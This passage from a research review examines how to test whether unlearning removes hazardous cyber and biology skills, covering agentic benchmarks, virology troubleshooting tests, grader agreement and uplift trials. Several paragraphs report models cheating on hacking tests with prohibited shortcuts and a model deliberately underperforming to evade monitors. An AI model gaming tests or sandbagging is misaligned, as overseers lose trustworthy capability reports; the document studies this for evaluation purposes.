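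Because success rates multiply from step to step, a small loss of skill can greatly lower the score on long tasks like these. If the 32 steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt, a model needs 98.4% reliability per step to finish 60% of the time. At 93% per step, it would finish about 10% of the time. After such a fall, an unlearned model could still perform nearly every step for a user who helped it past an occasional failure, so a researcher could mistake a small loss of skill for a great success. Researchers need scores for both single steps and the whole chain to tell a small loss of skill from a large one.

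### The missing test of unlearned models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared an unlearned model with the original on hazardous agentic tasks, or a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. Researchers have studied unlearning in agents, but mostly to protect private information or to control what an agent can retrieve.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in method. The researchers applied gradient difference, NPO and a third unlearning method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then gave the models a memory store and a search tool. The models were meant to forget facts about the invented authors in TOFU, so the study tests recall of harmless biographies. According to the paper, neither the memory store nor the searchable pages contained anything about those authors, so the experiment can't show whether an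 agent would look up facts it was meant to forget.

*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses "unlearning" in a different sense. It studies agents that can rebuild a skill from old files and records after it has been removed from their list of available skills. The paper's defence cleans up those records and blocks risky actions, which cut the success rate of such attempts from 100% to 11.4% over 88 test episodes. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so any knowledge stored in them remains.

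Some models in the agentic tests above were probably trained on filtered data, because most leading developers already do some basic filtering, as Rathi and Radford point out. The scores show what these models can do, but we can't tell what the filtering changed without a matching unfiltered model.

Claude Opus 4.7 has the same problem. ITPro, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Opus 4.7 still passed 48.6% of expert-level tasks in AISI's tests, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Anthropic's documentation that the model's cybersecurity skill was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.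 The effort may have had little effect, or it may have cancelled out an improvement the newer model would otherwise have shown. Finding out which would require testing a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

### Small models and floor effects

One likely reason for the gap is that unlearning researchers mostly work with small models. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, for example, and *AGT^AO* (2026) uses Zephyr-7B. Models of this size answer many WMDP questions correctly but would probably fail nearly every agentic task even before unlearning. In CyberGym, three 32-billion-parameter models specially trained to fix software solved at most 2.0% of the tasks. A model that solves 2% of Cybench solves fewer than one challenge on average, so its score has almost no room to fall. A researcher who overlooked this floor effect could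 report that an unlearned model has no hacking ability when the original had none either.

Data filtering faces a similar obstacle because O'Brien and colleagues' models are also small and never learned to act as agents. Rathi and Radford's models are even smaller, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

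*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that would suit a controlled comparison. It stores chosen capabilities in separate modules during training, so a single training run produces versions of a model with and without each capability. The study's largest model has 5 billion parameters, which is probably too few for difficult agentic tasks.

Researchers could avoid the floor by giving credit for intermediate steps, as Meta did on Hack The Box, where models that broke into none of the computers still completed 41% to 54% of the steps. They could also use a very large set of tasks. A model that solves 2% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks solves about 30, and a fall from 30 to 10 would be hard to attribute to chance.

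A third option is to start with a more capable model. CWM solved a quarter of the Cybench challenges, and anyone can download its parameters. It is about the same size as Yi-34B, on which Li and colleagues used RMU in 2024. Running RMU on CWM and repeating Meta's tests therefore looks feasible, though CWM solved only ten challenges, which leaves limited room to measure a loss. If researchers treated the two sets of results as separate samples, the drop would be statistically significant only if the unlearned model solved two challenges or fewer. Comparing the results challenge by challenge is more sensitive. The drop would then be significant if the unlearned model failed six of the challenges CWM had solved and solved no new ones.

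Such an experiment would also need harmless agentic tasks, such as ordinary software repairs, to check whether unlearning had damaged the model's ability to act as an agent. This could easily happen with RMU. An agent working on a security task reads many commands and error messages about the subject, and RMU is designed to disrupt the model's processing of such text. The agent might fail partway through a task that it had the knowledge to finish.

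### Refusals, settings and cheating

An agentic score can be low for reasons unrelated to skill, and refusal is the most common one in these studies. On Fragment Design, Claude Opus 4.6 refused at least half of the samples and scored 1.00 on those it attempted. If Liu and colleagues had counted the refusals as failures, its score would have been at most 0.50, below the 0.96 of Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing. A researcher comparing a model before and after unlearning could mistake a rise in refusals for a loss of ability.

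Whether a model refuses can depend on the scaffold. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the harmless fluorescent-protein task in two scaffolds, and refusals or content filters blocked it in only one. Some refusals are also hard to notice. Meta saw gpt-oss give general strategy advice on several Cybench challenges and then take no action, which Meta calls a possible "soft refusal". Safeguards can also hide ability across a whole set of tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests, but that the two perform about the same with safeguards on.

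Other failures come from misunderstandings. In CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation when no user was there to reply. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the protein-design task because it concluded, contrary to its instructions, that its computer lacked the necessary hardware. Either model might have continued after a one-sentence reply from a user.

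Test settings can change the score as much as a successful unlearning method might. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a 300-task subset of CyberGym with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, with a limit of 100 steps in both cases. (The best models now score much higher.) Testing an original model with high reasoning and its unlearned copy with minimal reasoning could therefore make skill appear to fall by about two thirds, even if unlearning had removed no knowledge.

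The choice of scaffold affects which tasks a model solves as well as how many. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds and found similar overall success rates. But the model solved different tasks in different scaffolds, and across all four it solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the best single result. A test with one scaffold can therefore miss much of what a model can do, including skills that survive unlearning.

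A score can also be too high, because solutions to many hacking challenges are online and a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that when researchers told two models not to use prior knowledge of the specific challenge, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7% (from 49 to 35 of 360 problems). The drop may be partly due to chance, and the instruction may have discouraged some legitimate reasoning. Even so, an unlearning method could lower a score by removing memorised solutions without weakening the general skill. CyberGym seems less exposed to this problem, as four models did no significantly better on faults from before their training cut-off dates than on later ones.

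Models also cheat on these tests. The Decoder reports that AISI checked five frontier models and found attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. The models used shortcuts and workarounds, and some took actions the rules prohibited. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports a larger audit of 1,518 runs, in which 22 models each attempted 23 Cybench challenges under three different prompts. If an agent obtains the flag without the intended attack, the scoring software may still record a success. An unlearned model that had lost the skill could then appear to have kept it, unless someone read the record of its actions.

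All of these tests except CyberGym are limited by how few tasks they have. ABC-Bench has three kinds of task with up to ten variations each, and AISI's results cover two simulated networks. Repeating the tasks gives a more precise estimate of how well a model does on them, but it doesn't show whether the model can carry out a procedure that the test leaves out.

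## How well can experts' questions and grades test practical skill?

Agentic tests work best when software can check the result. Much of the skill in a laboratory is working out why an experiment failed, and software cannot check a model's explanation by running it. Testing that skill takes people who have dealt with such failures themselves. They can write troubleshooting questions with fixed answers, which a computer can mark, or grade long answers that a model writes in its own words.

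### Questions from failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known set of troubleshooting questions. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, designed it to test tacit knowledge, which researchers learn from practice and colleagues and seldom write down. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

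SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer using web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. Like the makers of WMDP, SecureBio excluded material it considered too hazardous, in this case a small part of virology.

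In the recommended format, a question lists four to ten statements and the model must select every correct one. For example, a question might describe a loaf that came out flat even though the yeast foamed when the baker tested it, and ask which of these could explain the result: A. the kitchen was cold, B. the baker doubled the salt, C. the yeast was dead, D. the dough rose too long and collapsed, E. the baker brushed the loaf with milk. The correct answer is A, B and D, and a model that selects only A and B gets no credit.

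A model can select from five statements in 2⁵ = 32 ways, or 31 if it has to choose at least one. A blind guess is therefore right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of four options. Elimination also helps less. A model that is sure about three of the statements and guesses the other two is right 25% of the time, whereas a model that rules out two of four options in an ordinary question has a 50% chance.

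The strict rule also makes scores look lower than the knowledge behind them. If a model judges each statement correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, its score on five-statement questions would be:

| Statements judged correctly | Questions with all five correct |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 88% | 53% |
| 95% | 77% |

This helps to explain why expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions from the areas they had named as their own. They could also use the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). On the crude assumption above, an expert who judged about three quarters of the statements correctly would get that score. SecureBio suggests another reason, which is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual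 experts often depart from that consensus, while a model trained on the writing of the whole field may be good at finding it. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and some of those models may have been right.

Leading models now score more than twice as high as the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, above every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Models that anyone can download have reached similar scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of VCT. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and experts scored 21.1%.

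VCT tests practical knowledge better than WMDP does, but it still shows the model the possible causes and allows only one reply. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), who works on SecureBio's tests, calls VCT "pretty limited" because it covers only single-turn conversations. A baker who warms the kitchen and gets another flat loaf will come back with a new description, and VCT doesn't test whether the model would change its diagnosis after that kind of follow-up.

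### Planted errors and real ones

LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice tests for biology research assistants, assesses troubleshooting differently. For its ProtocolQA questions, FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that someone attempting a dangerous procedure could look up the correct protocol.

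A model that has memorized a published protocol can find an error planted in it by comparing the two versions, without working out why the error matters. If unlearning removes the memorized text, the model's score could drop while its ability to diagnose a failed experiment stays the same.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best ProtocolQA score more than doubled over that period. By the end, the best models had passed the expert baseline on the text part of VCT, but Justen does not report that they did so on ProtocolQA. These results don't show that ProtocolQA is the harder test, because FutureHouse's human experts could use tools on it and the models in the original study could not, as Luca Righetti noted in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk. VCT's scoring rule also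 penalizes a person much more for missing one statement.

Newer tests are meant to be closer to laboratory practice. *K-Bench* (2026) describes BenchBench-Protocol, which uses real changes that scientists made to published protocols rather than invented errors. It also describes a successor to LAB-Bench that requires free-form answers. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* pairs every task with a marking scheme written by experts. These tests have no simple answer key, so their scores depend on the graders.

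### Marking schemes

A marking scheme turns an expert's judgement of a long answer into a list of points that someone else can check. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 questions about research problems that only a few specialists could answer. Each question comes with a reference explanation and criteria listing the points an answer must contain and the errors it must not contain. The model being tested does not receive the explanation or the criteria.

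For the flat loaf, a grading scheme might require an answer to rule out dead yeast, suggest another cause and propose a check. It might also forbid advice to dissolve the yeast in boiling water. If graders only added up points, an answer that met all three requirements but included the forbidden advice could score 75%, even though following it would kill the yeast. If the scheme treats that advice as a critical error, the whole answer fails, so the grade reflects the practical result.

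The score can also depend on where a plan fails. Reflection AI commissioned a scheme with 14 pass-or-fail indicators for written plans of a hazardous virology procedure. Experts weighted the indicators by importance, and the indicators made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages. This gives some extra weight to an early failure, though much less than in a real procedure, where one failed stage can make all the later ones useless.

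Graders should also not know which model wrote an answer. A grader who knows that an answer came from an unlearned model may read an ambiguous sentence as a sign of ignorance, but read the same sentence more generously if it came from the original model. In the Reflection AI exercise, the people writing the plans did not know which model was helping them, but the description of the grading includes no similar precaution for the specialist who scored the plans.

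Experts' time is expensive, so models do much of the grading. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used a jury of three models, which graded each answer against the marking scheme by majority vote. A jury reduces the influence of one erratic grader but not of errors all three share. All three jurors were also among the 13 models under test, so each helped grade its own answers. The usual safeguard is to have specialists grade a sample of the same answers and measure how often the jury agrees with them. The model judge that Singh and colleagues checked agreed closely with people, but it was marking dates, names and places, which is much easier than judging whether an explanation of a failed experiment is sound.

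### How much graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It can be misleading when nearly all answers fail, as they should after successful unlearning. Suppose two specialists grade 100 answers from an unlearned model:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 4 | 8 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 80 |

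They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each grader passed only 12 answers. If they had chosen those 12 at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 79% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the same graders had each passed half of the original model's answers and again agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.68. The marks would then be much less reliable after unlearning than before, even though the graders agreed equally often.

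A developer would care most about the 20 answers that at least one grader passed, but both graders passed only four of them. The unlearned model's success rate would be 4% if the developer counted only the answers that both graders passed, and 20% if the developer counted every answer that either grader passed.

Descriptions of these tests often omit figures for how closely graders agree, though these are easy to calculate. Reflection AI explains how its jury voted on World-Class Biology but not how often the jurors agreed with one another or with specialists. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives a score of 53.2% ± 0.6% on the same test. That margin comes from repeated runs on the same questions, so it probably doesn't include the effect of using different graders. An older OpenAI study suggests that this effect could be large. The study treated an expert score of 8 out of 10 on a written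 task as a sign of increased concern, but according to Righetti, OpenAI admitted that this number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who was judging.

### Grades in release decisions

Developers use expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a known type of weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new type. Anthropic lists its sources of evidence as automated tests, trials with human participants, expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model for dangerous abilities) and outside assessments.

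Anthropic does not rely on a single score to decide whether a model crosses the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as crossing CB-1 because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as crossing it as a precaution. On the automated tests for CB-2, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger based on additional evidence and concluded that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2.

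The kind of evidence also varies between models. Anthropic's system card of February 2026 has separate sections on long-form virology tasks, a trial of help with virology protocols, expert red-teaming, and further red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the July card for Opus 5, the headings of both sections of biological results refer to automated evaluations. Anthropic says it may omit expensive methods, such as human trials, for models that are not its most capable. This is reasonable for deciding on safeguards, but two cards may therefore not contain the same expert-graded test.

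Red-teaming can find things that a fixed test misses. Three SecureBio specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of GPT-5.5. One version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study. It also misread some papers and kept defending a false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. These observations reveal more about practical skill than a percentage does, but the specialists asked whatever seemed promising and did not grade the answers. If the exercise were repeated on an unlearned copy, differences between the two sets of impressions could come from the questions rather than the unlearning.

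Reflection AI used its graded plans more directly, to help decide that Beam's biological risk should be rated "Limited". Ten people without scientific training wrote plans with help from Beam, and another ten had help from Kimi K3, a rival open model. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but the Kimi average falls to about 1.1 without one plan that scored 56. The apparent difference between the models therefore depends mostly on how one specialist marked one plan. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and concludes only that neither model gave novices material help.

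The "Limited" rating also means only that a model adds no material risk beyond comparable open models, so a model can score high and still be rated "Limited". Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models and about twice the experts' reference score of 31%. A rating relative to competitors can't show that unlearning removed a skill, because that requires comparing the model with its own earlier version.

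### What the reports leave out

Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to check an expert-graded result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a 23-item standard for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. These reports are from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

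Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. People who had only the internet scored 25% on a planning task, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. Five times 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, but the card did not include the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a marking scheme could spread dangerous information, but publishing the range would not.

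Secrecy can affect the test as well as the report. Reflection AI's experts left several key indicators out of their marking scheme so that the document would not be hazardous if it spread. A plan could therefore meet every listed criterion and still lack something essential, which makes a high score less alarming than it looks. The omissions do little to weaken the evidence from a low score, because a plan that fails the listed criteria would also fail the complete set.

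### The dispute over harder tests

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They consider VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, and say WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. Even so, they doubt that a high score on such questions shows that a model would help an amateur succeed. Written tests hardly measure physical skill or access to a laboratory, which some experts regard as the real obstacles. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards in 2025, because the tests had not ruled out the danger.

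Righetti had made a related complaint in 2024. When a model passes a knowledge test, sceptics reply that knowledge is not enough, and when it passes a troubleshooting test, they reply that a novice would not know what to ask. People are reassured when a model fails these tests, but few are convinced that it is dangerous when it passes. Righetti feared that models would pass every available test before anyone had one convincing enough to justify costly precautions. He wanted developers to agree in advance on much harder tests, ideally a large trial in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish.

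Easier tests can still rule out danger, as both critiques concede. A model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a long procedure, and a developer can check this with little effort for every new model. This argument no longer helps with the leading models, which outscore experts on VCT, but an unlearned model is supposed to fail. If it does fail, easy tests might seem to be enough.

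That conclusion is too quick, because the reply was about ordinary models. An ordinary model that fails VCT is probably weak at reasoning about biology in general, but a model that fails after unlearning may have kept its general reasoning. Its low score also results from training aimed at that subject, so the score may no longer indicate wider ability. A harder test is useful here because it can show whether a skill survives in a form that the easier test misses, which is a different reason from Righetti's.

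A model may also score low on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to do so. The finding doesn't suggest that unlearned models are hiding their abilities, but a low score can help rule out danger only if the model made a real attempt.

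### Testing before and after unlearning

None of the unlearning results described so far comes from VCT or a specialist-graded assessment. One obstacle used to be the floor effect, because most unlearning studies use small models, which score too low for a drop to show. Downloadable models now exceed 50% on VCT, which leaves plenty of room for scores to fall, but these models are very large. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Zephyr-7B, so unlearning experiments on it would cost far more.

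Researchers would need SecureBio to share the questions, since there are good reasons not to post them online. Its tests would then make a useful set, because several have a similar format but differ in how close they come to dangerous work:

| Test | Subject | Beam's score now | What a developer would want after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of particular concern | 61% | A large fall |
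| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Practical virology with possible dangerous uses | 52% | Depends on how much virology the developer means to remove |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 48.5% | Little change |

If only the first score fell, the model would have lost something specific, but if all three fell, it might just have become worse at reading lists of statements. The VCT result would be the hardest to interpret. SecureBio stresses that every technique in the test is standard in beneficial research, so a lower score could mean that the developer had removed a dangerous skill or that legitimate virologists had lost a useful assistant.

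Exact-match scores would need to be reported alongside the share of individual statements judged correctly, to show how much partial knowledge was left. On five-statement questions, a fall in the exact-match score from 53% to 8% could mean that the model had gone from judging 88% of statements correctly to 60%, even though it looks like an almost complete loss. The tests are also short, so if an unlearned model got three of the 100 pathogen questions right, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 9%.

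Evaluators should count refusals separately here too. Reflection AI marks them as wrong answers on these three tests, but SecureBio reports them alongside scores and found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen questions. A better solution is to apply unlearning to a version of the model without refusal training, like the one SecureBio used for some of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders should also read past an opening refusal. On one planning task, GPT-5.5 began every run by refusing, then often described an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request.

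For long answers, the same graders should mark the original and unlearned models' work together, in random order. If they mark them months apart, a change in their strictness could be mistaken for a change in the model. Scores for the same model can also vary between reports. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 53.2% on World-Class Biology in April, but its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The two results may come from different versions or settings of GPT-5.5, both of which would have to stay fixed in a comparison before and after unlearning.

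Blind grading would be difficult to maintain, because graders can tell which model wrote an answer full of repeated nonsense. Researchers could separate unreadable answers first and have specialists grade only the rest, as long as they report how many they set aside. They could also add a second turn to each question, in which a scripted user says the suggested fix did not work. An unlearned model that has kept only a stock answer should then do badly, while one that can still diagnose the problem should suggest another cause.

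## Do test scores predict what people achieve with a model's help?

A scripted user who reports that a fix did not work is still very different from a beginner at a laboratory bench, so uplift trials use real people. Researchers give some of them a model, leave the others with ordinary internet search, and compare what the two groups achieve. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance on the real task. Here, that means people should achieve more with the help of models that score higher.

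Two uplift studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much high-scoring models help. Both gave novices access to several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In one study, participants answered questions and solved problems on a computer, and those with models did far better than those without. In the other, participants worked in a laboratory, and those with models finished the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without.

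### Novices at a computer

The computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months, these ten worked on 206 questions from six tests, including VCT and LAB-Bench, alternating between having models and having only search. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python. Each of them usually attempted either one of the three ABC-Bench tasks or a six-part virology problem, which were longer, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the virology problem.

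After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with search alone and over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%.

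The unadjusted scores show how much the benefit varied:

| Test | Search only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-form virology was the only one of the eight tests on which models did not help. Participants received a published paper describing the laboratory system behind the problem. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting a paper, which left less for a model to add. Only about 15 people took part, so the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The team also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so they dropped the three affected marking criteria for human participants. This makes it hard to compare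 people with models working alone, but both groups of people had the same instructions.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. On VCT, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favours the novices because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The study's main limitation as evidence of predictive validity is that its outcome was itself a test score. A novice could do well by copying a model's answer, and about 80% of participants with models asked them directly for answers to key questions. The study therefore measures how much of a model's score is retained when a person uses the model to take the test. Novices with models often scored well below models working alone, with 25.3% against 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 42.2% against 60.5% on LAB-Bench. On Humanity's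 Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of the questions posted online.

The study has other weaknesses. The ten people who answered most of the questions switched between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of at random, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models, so they may have benefited more from the models than ordinary novices would. These weaknesses probably don't explain the fivefold difference on VCT, but they make the exact size of the benefit uncertain.

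### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

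The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which scientists make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team used a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in, and kept the tasks separate so that nobody completed the whole workflow. After a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids, participants could work on the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA.

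Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out what had gone wrong when an attempt failed. They could try as often as they liked. This comes much closer to testing procedural competence than any written test does, because advice had to work on real cells and DNA.

The team randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and internet search, and 76 to use search alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The models' safety classifiers, which block some dangerous requests, were off. The assessors received samples from both groups mixed together, so they did not know whose work they were judging.

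The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

### What nine successes can show

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (the risk ratio), with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

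The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. The usual approximation for the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

The standard error of the log ratio, 0.65, comes almost entirely from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the numbers of successes. A rough 95% interval is 0.79 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.65), about 3.6, which gives 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got a similar answer. Recruiting another hundred people who all failed would hardly have narrowed the interval. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

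Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The team expected, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of people would finish with search alone and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected lower rates of 12% and 27%, which were still far too high.

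The team calculates that, given the search-only group's 6.6% completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting the doubling would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the team had.

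The models may therefore have helped, but the trial counts against a benefit as large as the team had planned for. The top of the interval is 2.62 times the search-only rate, or about 17%, which is well below 40% and also below the 27% that the forecasters expected.

### Signs of modest help

More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative:

| Task | With models | Search only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
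|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came closest. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture difference was larger and statistically significant, with 80% of people with models succeeding against 63% of those without. That result deserves less weight, because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment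 creates, and because the team didn't correct for testing several tasks.

Part of the advantage in virus production probably came from cell culture, which participants had to pass first. Of those who passed it, 14 of 53 with models (26%) and 9 of 42 without (21%) went on to produce enough virus. The team also lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study, but before anyone matched the results to the groups. In both groups, 13% reached the task's separate intermediate milestone.

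To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis that they had not planned in advance. In simplified form, it treats the log-odds that person i succeeds at task j as

a_j + b_j × (1 if the person has models, otherwise 0) + s_i.

Here a_j reflects how easy the task is, b_j how much models help with it, and s_i how skilled the person is. The analysis assumes that the five values of b_j come from one common distribution. The estimate for a task with few successes, such as RNA measurement, therefore also draws on data from the other tasks, which makes it less likely to be extreme.

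For a typical new task of this kind, the estimated success rate with models is 1.4 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the estimated probability that models help at all is about 86%. An average over five tasks is a weak basis for predicting a sixth, but the estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

Progress through the tasks also suggests that models helped. The team divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards the earlier ones. In a separate analysis that allowed for this by using only the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%,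 depending on the task.

Active Site says in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect", but it also sees signs that models modestly improved people's laboratory work. That seems a fair reading of the results. The paper itself goes slightly beyond the evidence when it says that models improved cell-culture performance, because the planned comparison of success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

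### Why the two results differ

The gap looks larger than it is because the studies report different kinds of ratio. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, the computer-based study's odds ratio corresponds to accuracy about 3.6 times the baseline, with an interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The top of the laboratory interval, 2.62, is just inside that range, so low power could explain part of the gap. Chance alone probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pooled laboratory estimate of 1.4 is well below 3.6.

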